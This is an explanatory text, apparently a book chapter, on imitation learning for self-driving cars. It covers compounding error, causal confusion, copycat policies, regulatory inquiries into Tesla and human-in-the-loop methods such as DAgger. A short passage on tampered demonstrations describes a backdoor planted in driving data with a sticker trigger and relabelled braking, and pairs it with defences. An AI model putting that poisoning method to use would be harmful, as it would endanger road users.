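R is the highest possible total reward, N is the number of policies that training can choose from, and n is the number of complete demonstrations. The number of decisions, T, does not appear. If R is 1, N is a million and δ is 5 percent, about 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1, whether each drive lasts a minute or an hour.

The proof changes the second step of the earlier derivation. Foster and colleagues put an upper limit on the chance that the policy disagrees with the demonstrator anywhere in a run, instead of adding up T separate chances of a mistake. The policy and the demonstrator face the same situations until they first disagree, so this chance is the same whichever of them is driving.

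The result requires that one of the available policies match the demonstrator exactly and that the policy use the same learned rule throughout the drive, as most networks do. The total reward must also have a fixed limit. If each second of good driving earns its own reward, R and the possible shortfall both grow with the length of the drive, but only in proportion to it. Because n is the number of complete demonstrations, an hour-long task requires hour-long recordings.

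Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, argue that the first condition does not help when actions are continuous. If the driver steers 3.10 degrees and the policy steers 3.11, they count as disagreeing. An extremely accurate policy can therefore disagree at almost every step, which makes the guarantee useless. Dividing the steering range into tokens makes exact agreement possible but introduces rounding errors that can grow in the same way.

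They then proved that, for some systems, error grows exponentially. In the first family of problems, the system is stable with or without the demonstrator, and the demonstrator's actions vary smoothly. Even so, the error in driving can be at least a constant times 1.05ᵀ as large as the error on the demonstrations, up to a ceiling, where T is the number of steps. After 100 steps, 1.05ᵀ is about 131. In the second family, the system is unstable without the demonstrator, and the factor is 2ᵀ, which reaches 1,024 after ten steps. No method that learns only from the demonstrations can avoid this second result.

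Small mistakes can grow because good demonstrations can leave out how the system responds to a correction. Suppose a robot learns to reverse from recordings of steering and position in which the driver always goes straight. The recordings look the same whether or not the car has a trailer, yet turning the wheel to the right while reversing sends a trailer to the left.

A one-dimensional example from Simchowitz and colleagues shows why a policy can't just compromise. The offset is x, the correction is u, and the next offset is either 1.02x + u or −1.02x + u. The demonstrator keeps x at zero, so nobody can tell from the recordings which formula is true. If the policy uses u = −1.02x, it removes the offset under the first formula but more than doubles its size at every step under the second. Doing nothing is the safest choice, but the offset still grows in size by 2 percent per step under either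 formula.

| | Foster and colleagues | Simchowitz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The policy can match them exactly | Continuous, so the policy can only come close |
| Policy | Uses the same learned rule at every step | In stable systems: smooth, without memory, and with randomness that does not depend on the situation. In unstable systems: any |
| Demonstrations | No special coverage needed | Too narrow to show how the system responds away from the path |
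| Effect of a longer task | None, if the total reward has a fixed limit | Error can grow exponentially |

The first row matters most, but the exponential results describe worst cases constructed for proofs and don't apply to every continuous task. When Foster and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, its shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that ordinary behavior cloning avoids exponential growth if the demonstrations cover enough of the area around the demonstrator's usual path. An engineer can therefore limit the growth of errors by changing either the policy or the recordings.

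### Executing several actions at a time

Action chunking, which can stop a policy from switching between two ways around an obstacle, can also limit compounding error. The policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation, and the robot carries out several of them before using a new observation. If the policy's responses to new observations make the error grow, responding less often can help, even though driving briefly without feedback seems risky.

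Suppose an offset shrinks by 10 percent at each step, but each new response from the policy multiplies it by 1.5. If the policy responds at every step, the offset changes by a factor of 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 per step and grows quickly. If the policy responds once every eight steps, the offset changes by a factor of 1.5 × 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.65 over each eight-step chunk, so it shrinks.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that action chunking limits the growth of errors under certain conditions. The real system must be open-loop stable. The policy must not react too abruptly to small changes, and it must be stable in the explicit or implicit model of the system that it uses to predict its actions, though that model need not be accurate. If the chunks are long enough, the total error while driving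 is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, however long the task. The necessary chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system.

One test of this used a simulated robot arm that had to hang up a tool. A trained policy provided 100 demonstrations. Carrying out slightly longer chunks of actions greatly increased the success rate, while predicting a long sequence and using only its first action helped much less. The policy in these tests set target positions for the hand, and a separate fast controller moved the arm to them. Because of that controller, the policy was acting on a stable system. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner without such a controller, chunking made performance much worse.

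A car whose policy sets the steering angle directly is closer to the runner, because its lane position is not open-loop stable, meaning that a small steering error makes the car drift out of its lane unless it is corrected. The car is closer to the robot arm if the policy instead chooses a path fixed to the road and a separate controller keeps measuring and correcting the car's position. Even then, a chunk of eight actions lasts 0.8 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 11 meters, so another system must be able to interrupt the chunk if a child runs into the road.

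### Adding noise while recording

Changing how demonstrations are recorded can help even when the system is not open-loop stable. In *noise injection*, a computer adds small random disturbances to the demonstrator's actions, and the recording captures how the demonstrator responds. Zhang and colleagues describe the procedure as follows.

1. At each moment, the demonstrator chooses an action u for the current situation.
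2. The robot carries out u + σz, where z is random and σ sets the size of the disturbance.
3. The log stores u as the correct action, without the disturbance.
4. The demonstrator carries on from wherever the disturbance has taken the robot.
5. Engineers train the policy on a mixture of disturbed and ordinary demonstrations.

The guarantee requires that the demonstrator makes the system closed-loop stable, that the system and the policies respond smoothly, without sudden jumps, and that σ is not too large. The total error while driving is then at most proportional to T/σ² times the error on the mixed recordings, so it no longer grows exponentially. Larger disturbances lower this bound, but smoothness limits how large they can be.

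Random noise is enough because a policy's mistakes also reach the car through its controls. Noise in the steering pushes the car in the same directions as steering errors would, and farthest in the directions where errors grow fastest. The recordings therefore contain the most examples of recovery from the fastest-growing errors, which is where the policy most needs them.

On HalfCheetah, noise injection improved performance about as much as DAgger, a method in which an expert labels situations from the robot's own practice runs, and it needed only one round of data collection. When the noise was large, storing the disturbed action as the correct one was disastrous. The share of ordinary demonstrations made little difference once there were enough disturbed ones, though theory predicts a lasting error if every demonstration is disturbed. The demonstrators in these experiments were trained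 policies, which respond instantly and consistently.

If a computer turns the front wheels by one extra degree for half a second at 50 km/h, the car ends up 2.6 degrees off course and drifts sideways at 0.6 meters per second. If the driver takes another second to respond, the car is by then almost 80 centimeters from its original path. Recordings of drivers correcting such disturbances should therefore be made on a closed track or in a simulator, at least until the team knows how large a disturbance its drivers can handle. As with lane assistance, the log must also store the disturbance separately from the driver's steering, so that engineers can subtract it.

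### Demonstration coverage in a 2026 driving study

Kieto's small study *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (September 2026) shows how hard it is to get varied driving data, even in a simulator. A policy trained on about seven minutes of manual driving could follow the road, but about one run in ten ended in a collision. The failures tended to occur where there was little data, so Kieto collected more driving data and eventually wrote a program to control what the recordings contained.

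The program listed every starting point on the map and found the possible turns at the next junction. CARLA's autopilot then drove for 30 seconds at 18 miles per hour. Because the autopilot turned at random, the program checked which turn it had made and kept the recording only if the training set still needed an example of that turn. Each drive started up to 0.25 meters and 3 degrees off the center line. The final training set contained 448 recordings, or about 3.3 hours.

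Although the recordings were balanced, 89 percent of the training examples showed straight driving, 6 percent left turns and 5 percent right turns, because a 30-second drive with one turn consists mostly of straight road. Late in training, the policy's average squared error was more than twice as high on turns as on straight road. A team should therefore measure coverage in training examples rather than in drives or kilometers.

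Kieto reports that the policy drove for hours without a collision, including on new routes, and could also drive in a town that was not in the training data. It sometimes left the road and found its way back, although the only errors in the recordings were the small starting ones. The policy made 20 decisions a second, or 72,000 an hour, so it must have been correcting many of its own small errors.

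These are Kieto's observations, not measured results. They do not show that better coverage made the difference, because the amount of data and the demonstrator also changed between the first policy and the last. The policy also received the exact position of the lane center from the simulator's map, which makes it much easier to return to it. There was no other traffic, and the autopilot ignored traffic lights and signs. Kieto proposes training on 7 minutes, 30 minutes, 1 hour and 3.3 hours of the same kind of recording, which would at least isolate the effect of the amount of data.

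### How compounding error shows in logs

A typical sign of growing mistakes is a policy that predicts well but drives badly. Bagnell describes a policy for a racing game whose error on held-out recordings was close to its training error, yet it failed three or four times per lap. No amount of additional data from ordinary demonstrations fixed this. In an experiment by Simchowitz and colleagues, the policy's driving got worse during training while its validation loss was still falling. Engineers should therefore compare offsets while driving as well as losses, even when choosing among saved versions of one network.

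Within a single drive, the car's offset from its path grows by a similar percentage in each interval. If the offset is 4.0, 5.9 and 8.8 centimeters at two-second intervals, each value is about 1.5 times the one before, or 2 percent growth per step. A small, constant heading error would instead add the same distance each time, giving 4.0, 5.9 and 7.8 centimeters. A policy that overcorrects can also make the car weave from side to side, a little farther each time.

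The cause often comes well before the event that makes a person take over. An offset that grows by 2 percent per step and reaches 50 centimeters was already about 19 centimeters five seconds earlier, so a log that stores only those five seconds misses the start. Plotting the offset against the time since a person last had control also helps show whether errors are compounding. If they are, the offset tends to be small just after each handover and to grow from there.

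Engineers can tell compounding error from a misreading of the road by giving the policy a recording of a human driving in the same place. If the policy steers correctly from the human's position but not from its own, its earlier errors have probably taken it outside its training data. If it steers wrongly from both, it would probably have failed there even without drifting.

Engineers can then measure how far off course the car can be and still recover. Kieto proposes starting the car 1, 2 or 3 meters to either side of the lane center, pointing straight ahead or turned by 15 or 30 degrees. The policy passes if, within five seconds and without a collision, it brings the car to within half a meter of the correct position and 5 degrees of the correct heading, and keeps it there for one second.

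## Wrong cues, copied faults and missing situations

A policy that always returns to the center of the lane can still brake for the wrong reason, speed past a school or do nothing when a child runs into the road. More recordings of the same kind may not fix these faults, which arise because the recordings contain a misleading cue, the drivers share a bad habit, or nobody recorded the situation.

### The brake light on the dashboard

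Causal confusion means relying on a cue that accompanies the demonstrator's action but does not cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example in which two policies learn from the same recordings of a driver. One receives a picture of the windshield and the dashboard, including a light that comes on when the driver brakes, while the other receives the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's braking accurately, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is a result of braking.

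The stop from 50 km/h shows why training doesn't correct this. It yields 86 pairs of observation and action. The light is off in the first pair, because the driver is only starting to brake, and on in the other 85. The rule "brake when the light is on" therefore gets 98.8 percent of the decisions right, and a thousand more stops would not change that figure. But when the policy drives, nobody else presses the brake, so the light never comes on and the car never brakes.

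De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in simple control tasks and Atari games. They gave one policy the usual information and another the same information plus the previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number on the screen. The second policy needed many more demonstrations to match the first, or never matched it. In Pong, the second policy predicted held-out actions better but scored lower when it played.

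In an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, adding the car's recent path to the policy's input improved its predictions on held-out recordings. But the average distance driven fell from 269 to 145, interventions rose from 1.3 to 2.9, and collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5, though the number of collisions varied widely.

### Copying the previous action

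The recent path is a misleading cue because it reveals what the driver just did, and drivers seldom change their actions from one moment to the next. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) calls this the *copycat problem* and illustrates it with a red light. Suppose a driver makes ten decisions a second, waits for 30 seconds and sets off at the 300th decision. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is right 299 times out of 300, but on the road it would repeat its own previous action and never set off.

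A car that copies its own previous action can stay stopped because it is already stopped, which is known as the *inertia problem*. Chuang, Yang and colleagues observed this in the CARLA simulator (*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, 2022). In one run, the car stopped for a pedestrian and never set off again. In many other runs, the car also stayed stopped until time ran out. Copying can also make a moving car brake late or not at all when somebody steps into the road.

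Removing earlier images is a poor solution, because a single image doesn't show whether the truck ahead is moving. Chuang and colleagues compared several alternatives using 100 hours of driving demonstrated by a program. The table gives the number of successful drives out of 100, averaged over three training runs, in dense traffic in the town where the demonstrations took place.

| Method | How it works | Successes |
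|---|---|---|
| Current image only | The policy receives no past images | 13 |
| Past images | The policy receives six past images as well | 34 |
| Adversarial training | A second network tries to recover the previous action from the policy's internal signals, and training makes this harder | 31 |
| Random removal | Training hides past images at random | 36 |
| Keyframe weighting | Moments when the action changes count for more | 42 |
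| DAgger | An expert labels situations from the policy's own practice | 43 |
| Predicting the change | One part of the network predicts how the action will change | 52 |

The last method is Chuang and colleagues' own. One part of the network receives the past images and learns to predict aₜ − aₜ₋₁, the difference between the current action and the previous one. Knowing the previous action is of little use for this, so this part has to detect events that make a driver do something different. Another part combines the information the first part extracts with the current image to predict the action itself. Neither part is enough alone, and the car failed every drive when it used only the part that predicts changes.

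All of these remedies have drawbacks. Adversarial training is hard to get right with images, and here it did slightly worse than no remedy. Keyframe weighting also gives more weight to a nervous driver's unnecessary corrections. DAgger needed 150,000 expert labels and practice runs in which the policy could crash. The best method still failed about half of the drives. The researchers withheld the car's speed to make memory necessary. A policy in an ordinary car would have the speed, so it would lose less by giving up past images.

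De Haan and colleagues proposed a remedy for cases where nobody knows which cue is misleading.

1. Engineers describe each scene as a list x of n separate features, such as a pedestrian, the brake light and the car's speed.
2. They train one network while hiding random features. A list G of ones and zeros records which features remain, and the network receives both: π_G(x) = f(x ⊙ G, G), where ⊙ means multiplying the two lists item by item.
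3. They try out different lists. Either the policy drives with each list and earns a reward, or an expert gives the right action in situations where the lists lead to very different actions.
4. A simple statistical model estimates how much each feature helps or hurts, and the engineers keep the best list.

According to de Haan and colleagues, this method needs far fewer expert answers than DAgger. But a camera image doesn't come as a list of features, and even 20 features can be combined in more than a million ways. If the policies are judged by the reward they earn while driving, some will wait for the brake light before braking, so the tests should be run in a simulator.

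### Testing for a wrong cue

The easiest test needs only driving logs. Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next action from the previous nine, once on an expert's actions and once on those of a policy that had learned from the expert. If the policy's actions are much easier to predict, the policy is probably copying its own previous actions. They found this pattern in all six of their simulated tasks. In the humanoid task, the prediction error was nearly 40 times lower for the policy than for the expert. More predictable policies also tended to perform worse.

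Chuang and colleagues tested this more directly. They took moments when the car was moving and the policy had chosen to keep going, then replaced all the past images with copies of the current one, so that the car appeared to be standing still. With an ordinary policy, 41 percent of the decisions changed to "stop," even with a clear road and no red light. Their method reduced this to 16 percent. To test for the inertia problem, a team can place the car at a green light with an empty road ahead and a history of standing still, and measure how long it takes to set off.

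### The drone whose shortcut moved

Shortcuts can be persistent, as *Aero-VPA* (Lee, November 2026) shows. Lee trained a policy to fly a simulated drone through forests, using about 5.5 million frames from an expert program. The policy received the camera image, the goal, the drone's measured velocity and the last command. Its commands had a median error of 0.02 m/s on held-out recordings, but it failed all 60 missions.

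Lee found the reason with a *swap test*.

1. Give the policy a frame from a recording and note its command.
2. Replace one input, such as the image, with the same input from another frame.
3. Measure how much the command changes, and whether it moves toward the expert's action in the other frame.

The expert's actions in two frames typically differed by 1.13 m/s. Swapping the last command changed the policy's output by 0.85 m/s, while swapping the image or the goal changed it by 0.01 m/s. The policy was repeating its last command and barely using the camera.

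When Lee hid the last command, the policy copied the measured velocity instead and again failed every mission. Lee then used DAgger, in which an expert program labeled the practice flights and took over in dangerous moments. The table shows how the policies later performed without the expert.

| Training | Inputs hidden | What the policy mainly copied | Successful missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | None | Last command | 0 of 60 |
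| Demonstrations only | Last command | Velocity | 0 of 60 |
| One round of practice | None | Last command | 38 of 180 |
| Three rounds | Last command | Velocity | 20 of 180 |
| Three rounds | Both, in half of the training frames | Last command | 28 of 180 |
| Three rounds | Both | Neither, directly | 24 of 180 |

Hiding both inputs largely ended the direct copying, and the image and the goal began to affect the command. But the policy imitated the expert poorly, with a median error of 0.31 m/s, and flew no better. Lee trained each version only once, so the differences between 20 and 38 successes may be partly luck. The evidence that the shortcut moved is stronger, because the swap test measured it directly on 5,000 frames.

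The result matters for cars because their last action can also be inferred from many sources, including the speedometer, the steering sensor and the movement between two images, so hiding one leaves the others. Lee notes that Codevilla and colleagues had earlier described the inertia problem in driving policies that received their own speed as input.

A team should therefore repeat the swap test on every input after each fix, using situations from the policy's own runs as well as human recordings. On the expert's flights, the policy with one round of practice seemed to ignore the camera. But in situations from its own flights, swapping the camera image changed its command by a median of 0.17 m/s, and by at least 1.41 m/s in a tenth of the cases.

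The greatest improvement came from adding a safety layer without changing the policy. The layer stored obstacles detected in the last 15 seconds, limited movement toward them and into areas outside the camera's view, and backed the drone away when it came too close. It raised the best policy's success rate from 21 to 52 percent and cut crashes from 72 to 22 percent of missions. Missions that ran out of time rose from 3 to 23 percent, so some that would have crashed ran out of time instead. The drone flew among stationary trees at an average of just over 1 m/s, conditions very different from city traffic.

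### Bad habits in the recordings

A policy can also break the law because it imitates people correctly. Suppose 60 percent of the recorded drivers roll through a stop sign at 6 km/h and the rest stop. A policy that picks each action as often as the drivers did will roll through 60 percent of the time, and one that always picks the most common action will roll through every time. A policy trained with squared error will average the two speeds and cross the line at 3.6 km/h, never stopping. More recordings of the same drivers would not fix this, because they would only bring the policy closer to these figures.

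Removing rolling stops from the recordings is fairly simple, but removing speeding can create a wrong cue. If most people exceed the limit on an empty road, the remaining recordings will come mainly from heavy traffic. A policy may then learn to keep to the limit only when it is behind another car. Engineers can avoid this by keeping the speeding drives and replacing the recorded speeds with legal ones. The car would then reach the next traffic light at a different time, so they have to recalculate the rest of the drive in a simulator.

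A team can test whether a policy learned a violation from its demonstrators.

1. Count how often the drivers broke the rule in places where it applied.
2. Let the policy drive through the same places in simulation, and count its violations.
3. Train one new version without the drivers' violations, and another without the same number of randomly chosen recordings.
4. Test both versions in the same places.

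If removing the violations from the training data helps and removing random recordings doesn't, the policy was probably copying the drivers. If the policy breaks the rule mainly where the drivers followed it, the cause is more likely a misread sign, a wrong cue or a software setting.

### The inquiries into Tesla

Only someone with access to the training data can run that test, so outsiders can learn little about the cause of violations from public records. On October 7, 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a level 2 system that the driver has to supervise. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2.9 million cars and lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people.

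Most of the reports describe cars that entered an intersection against a red light or moved into an oncoming lane. Some of the cars apparently stopped at the red light and then drove through it. People seldom do that, so imitation is not the obvious explanation. The driving policy may instead have learned to follow a wrong cue, such as cars in the next lane setting off, but nothing in the record confirms this. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action, so the layout or the signals there may have contributed.

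By December 3, 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from its mandatory reporting system and 4 media reports. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation and including what the system detected, what it planned and what the driver did. Such a timeline can show whether the system misread a signal or read it correctly and responded badly, but not whether it learned the bad response from human drivers.

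NHTSA (2026) later gave Tesla until February 23, 2026 to answer parts of the letter. In January, Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand. NHTSA does not appear to have issued a notice closing or upgrading the inquiry since then, so it was probably still at this preliminary stage in early December 2026.

A newer complaint concerns speeding, which is common among human drivers. On October 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (NHTSA, 2026) lists four incidents, three of them from social media, and no crashes. This is not yet an investigation. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the agency has until about January 21, 2027 to grant or deny the petition.

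Four incidents aren't enough to calculate a rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many trips the cars make through school zones. Even the size of the fleet is uncertain. The agency estimates it at 1,000, but Lambert suspects this figure includes cars that are registered but not yet in service.

If the allegation is true, imitation is only one possible cause. The car might have missed the sign, used an outdated map or misjudged whether the school's hours applied. School-zone limits often apply for only part of the day, so most recordings of the same street may show people legally driving faster. Tesla also lets drivers of its supervised cars choose a speed profile, so speed depends partly on settings. Release notes from November 2026, which appear in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), list improved speed handling in school zones, but this could address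 any of these causes.

The inquiry and the petition therefore record alleged or observed behavior, but do not establish that imitation caused it. In Tesla's 2022 recall over rolling stops, by contrast, engineers had programmed the behavior as an option, so they could remove it by switching the option off. To remove a learned habit, developers have to change the training data or the reward, or add a check that blocks the action.

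### Emergencies that careful drivers avoid

Recordings of good drivers contain few emergencies because good drivers prevent them. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van, 12 meters ahead of the car. A driver who has slowed to 30 km/h and reacts in 0.3 seconds can stop in time by braking at about 3.7 m/s². A driver doing 50 km/h who reacts just as fast and brakes at 8 m/s² will still reach the child at about 30 km/h. The careful driver's recording contains the slow approach and a firm stop. If the policy fails to copy the slow approach, it will need emergency braking that the recording doesn't show.

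Even a large collection contains few examples of any one emergency. Suppose drivers encounter a certain kind once every 100,000 kilometers. The 5.6 million miles (9 million kilometers) of driving that Waymo's researchers used would contain about 90 cases. If each lasts three seconds, at ten readings a second, the emergencies supply 2,700 of the 16 billion training pairs, or about one in six million. With the scaled loss described earlier, a policy that does nothing when it should brake at 8 m/s² adds 100 to the sum for each of those pairs. Together they raise the average loss by less than 0.00002, so a policy that fails in every such emergency can still look almost perfect when judged by its average loss.

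In Aero-VPA, a trained policy regularly faced a problem that was rare in the expert's demonstrations. The right direction was outside the camera's view, or the camera had no valid distance reading there, in 3.7 percent of frames from the expert's flights and 34 percent in situations that the policy had flown into.

Developers can find or create such cases in several ways.

| Source | What developers do | Main weakness |
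|---|---|---|
| Fleet recordings | Search for hard braking, swerves and near misses | The driver may have reacted badly |
| Edited recordings | Add a road user to a real drive, or change how one moves | Other people in the recording don't react to the change |
| Simulation | Build the whole scene and vary it | Simulated people may behave unrealistically |
| Closed track | Send a soft dummy into the car's path | Each example takes time to stage |
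| Online video | Train the vision network on unusual scenes | The recordings lack the driver's controls |

In its November 2026 release notes, Tesla credits a vision network trained on millions of internet videos with a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions. The figure is Tesla's own. Recognizing unusual objects better also does not by itself teach a car how to respond to them.

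Engineers could create examples of the child behind the van by adding the child to a recorded drive at many distances and calculating the right action for each. A program usually does the calculation, because asking people to practice real emergencies is dangerous. The program must use only what the car's sensors could detect at that moment. If it uses the hidden child's position to brake early, the policy receives examples of hard braking beside what looks like an ordinary parked van, and may learn to brake for vans.

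Generated scenes can add other wrong cues. If the only artificial-looking images in the training data contain a child, the policy may learn to brake for the artificial look. Engineers should also use the same software to create scenes in which nothing happens.

They also have to watch how often the rare case appears. Suppose one in 1,000 vague shapes at the roadside is a child, the rest are bags or shadows, and the policy can't tell them apart. If the training data shows children as often as bags and shadows combined, a policy trained with the logarithmic loss will give emergency braking a probability of about 50 percent for every such shape. That could cause rear-end collisions. Slowing down a little until the image is clearer is usually the better response, so the generated scenes should include examples of that too.

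To test for a missing situation, a team can build a simple scene and change one thing at a time. With the same reaction time and braking as above, a car at 50 km/h needs about 16 meters to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 12 meters ahead, no policy can stop in time from that speed. But a policy that also hits a pedestrian who steps out at 25 meters has a fault. The team should then look for similar cases in the training data, add new examples at some distances and test at others. If a few hundred examples also fix the problem at the test distances, the situation was probably missing from the data. If they don't, the cause may be the camera or a wrong cue.

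Poor visibility needs its own test because the car has to detect when its sensors are no longer reliable. In March 2026 the US regulator, NHTSA, upgraded a separate inquiry into crashes involving Tesla's system in conditions such as glare. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility, or did not warn the driver, until immediately before the crash. A team can gradually add glare or fog to the images and check that the car slows down or requests help in time.

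### Tampered demonstrations

Someone with access to the recordings could also add a fault on purpose. For example, an attacker could edit a small sticker onto a few stop signs in the images and change the driver's recorded braking to acceleration. The policy would drive normally until it met a sign with that sticker, so ordinary tests would not reveal the problem, and adding more untampered recordings might not remove it. Teams can make tampering harder by storing a digital fingerprint of each recording as soon as the drive ends and by checking that the pedals, speed and images agree. They can also test for tampering by training a version of the policy without one contributor's recordings and comparing it with the full version on that contributor's scenes. Where the two disagree sharply, a person should look at the recordings.

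## Supervised practice with corrections, requests for help and trial and error

Once a robot drives fairly well, it can practice under supervision. A person can label its mistakes afterward, take over when they happen, or step in when the robot asks for help. The robot can also learn by trial and error, which can make it drive better than its teachers but can also lead it to drive in ways nobody wanted.

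### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation."

1. The expert drives, and engineers train a first policy on the recording.
2. The robot drives with its current policy. In early rounds, the expert's action may replace the robot's with a probability β, which shrinks from round to round.
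3. For every situation the robot reached, the expert gives the action that he or she would have taken.
4. Engineers add these pairs to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the policy that does best in validation.

After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies:

J(robot) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant

J is the total penalty for a drive with T decisions, each of which adds between 0 and 1. ε is the error rate of the best available policy, averaged over the situations reached in all rounds. u is the most that one wrong action can add to J if the expert drives from then on.

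Suppose the expert can undo any mistake within two seconds, or 20 decisions, and ε is 0.1 percent. For a one-minute drive, uTε is 20 × 600 × 0.001 = 12, compared with 360 under the quadratic bound for behavior cloning. But nobody can undo a collision, and after one, u can be as large as the number of decisions left in the drive. The proof also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, which is generally not true of neural networks. It requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, which is 12,000 here, while real driving experiments may use five.

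Labeling is also a burden, since an hour of practice at ten decisions a second requires 36,000 labels, which would take 100 hours at ten seconds each. Labeling during the drive is faster but less reliable, as Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) explain in *HG-DAgger*. If the robot ignores the expert's steering, the expert can't feel whether that steering was right. If control switches at random between the expert and the robot, the car seems to respond late, and the expert may overcorrect, in the same way that pilots can make an aircraft oscillate.

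### Letting a person take over

In Kelly and colleagues' version, HG-DAgger ("HG" stands for "human-gated"), the expert takes over when the robot gets into danger, drives back to safety without interruption, and then returns control. The method adds only the expert's driving to the training data.

The researchers compared the two methods on a two-lane road with a stationary car about every 30 meters. Each policy started from 10,000 expert labels and received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In the tests on a real car, the obstacles were simulated, and one person drove with a second steering wheel while a safety driver watched. Behavior cloning collided once and left the road six times, DAgger collided once and left the road once, and HG-DAgger did neither. Each method drove only about a kilometer, so Kelly and colleagues treat these results as a reason for further tests. In simulation,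 DAgger became less stable in later rounds as the robot gained more control, perhaps because the apparent delay had spoiled the labels.

They also measured the robot's *doubt*, which is how much the outputs of several networks trained for the same task differ. The software logged the doubt at every takeover and set a threshold equal to the average of the last quarter of these values. In simulation, policies had 0.6 collisions per kilometer when they started in situations where doubt was below the threshold, and 7.5 when it was above.

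Kelly and colleagues warn that their method is unsuitable where a person can't recognize danger and react quickly.

### Learning from the timing of a takeover

HG-DAgger learns nothing directly from the long stretches in which the expert leaves the robot alone. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) presents Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), a method that uses these stretches too. EIL assumes the robot's driving is good enough while nobody intervenes. When the expert takes over, EIL treats the situation just before the takeover as bad and the expert's driving as an example of how to recover. Training turns these judgments into constraints on a function that scores each action in each situation.

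EIL learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute. The researchers tested it with a human expert on a real and a simulated driving task. The one-minute figure excludes the time the expert spent watching the robot drive, so it understates the expert's work.

The method depends on the supervisor taking over promptly. Suppose a car's offset from its path grows by 2 percent per 0.1-second step, and a distracted supervisor takes over at 50 centimeters instead of 20. The takeover comes about 4.6 seconds late, and EIL may treat much of the drift in between as good driving. HG-DAgger's recording never shows how to stop the drift early, because the car is already pointing toward the center when the supervisor steers it back past the 20-centimeter mark.

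Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, describe a successor that allows for late takeovers. They assume that a supervisor adds up the robot's errors over a recent window and takes over when the total exceeds a personal tolerance α:

Σ c(sᵢ, aᵢ) > α

Here c is the cost of taking action aᵢ in situation sᵢ. After each takeover, the supervisor rates the delay from 1 to 4. A rating of 1 means a minor mistake had occurred, 2 a serious one, 3 that a crash was imminent, and 4 that it was too late.

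With these ratings, the software can compare some stretches of driving. If a supervisor with a tolerance of 3 took over during stretch A, the errors in A came to more than 3. If a supervisor with a tolerance of 1 let stretch B continue, the errors in B came to no more than 1, so A was worse. If the tolerances were reversed, either stretch could be worse. The software learns a cost function from many such comparisons, then trains the policy to keep that cost low while imitating the expert.

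The table shows the percentage of simulated drives that ended in a collision, off the road or on the wrong side of it.

| Task | HG-DAgger | EIL | Successor to EIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 85 | 100 | 34 |
| Roundabout | 36 | 30 | 24 |
| Intersection | 45 | 44 | 40 |

The gain is largest on the highway, where the researchers collected more than 2,200 interventions. With less accurate delay ratings, the failure rate there rose from 34 to 58 percent. Even a 24 percent failure rate is far too high for a road, and the simulator shows traffic from above in two dimensions, so the study is better evidence about the effect of late corrections than about whether a system is ready to drive. A separate experiment tested the effect of delay alone by training HG-DAgger on equal amounts of prompt and late corrections for a simulated humanoid. Late corrections tripled the rate at which runs ended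 early.

### Keeping supervisors attentive, and what to record

The supervisors in Zhu and colleagues' driving tests knew what the researchers were studying, but they still sometimes reacted too late or waited to see whether the robot would recover. The problem may get worse as the robot improves. If a car averages 50 km/h and needs help once every 1,000 kilometers, its supervisor has to stay alert for 20 hours to catch the few seconds when it needs help.

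A drop in takeovers, which a company might require before release, can mean that the robot drives better or that its supervisor watches less closely. To tell which, a team can have a second person review random stretches without takeovers and count the errors the supervisor missed. On a closed track, the team can also add a small steering fault without warning and time the supervisor's response. Shorter shifts and a camera that detects when the supervisor looks away should help, but neither gives a person time to respond to a fault that causes a crash within half a second.

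Takeovers by customers are harder to learn from. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) notes that learning from interventions works well only if the expert intervenes consistently, which average drivers can't be expected to do. A customer may also take over for reasons unrelated to how the car is driving, such as stopping for coffee.

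| Record for each takeover | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before | The error may begin long before the danger is visible |
| The robot's proposed actions, including while the person drives | Engineers can see whether it would have corrected itself |
| Who started the takeover, and why | A change of destination is not a driving error |
| Times of any request, the first human input and the return of control | They reveal slow responses and handovers made too early |
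| The supervisor's delay rating | It shows how far back to look for the cause |
| The robot's doubt | Low doubt before a dangerous error means the robot would not have asked for help |
| What the supervisor saw | The robot's sensors may have missed it |
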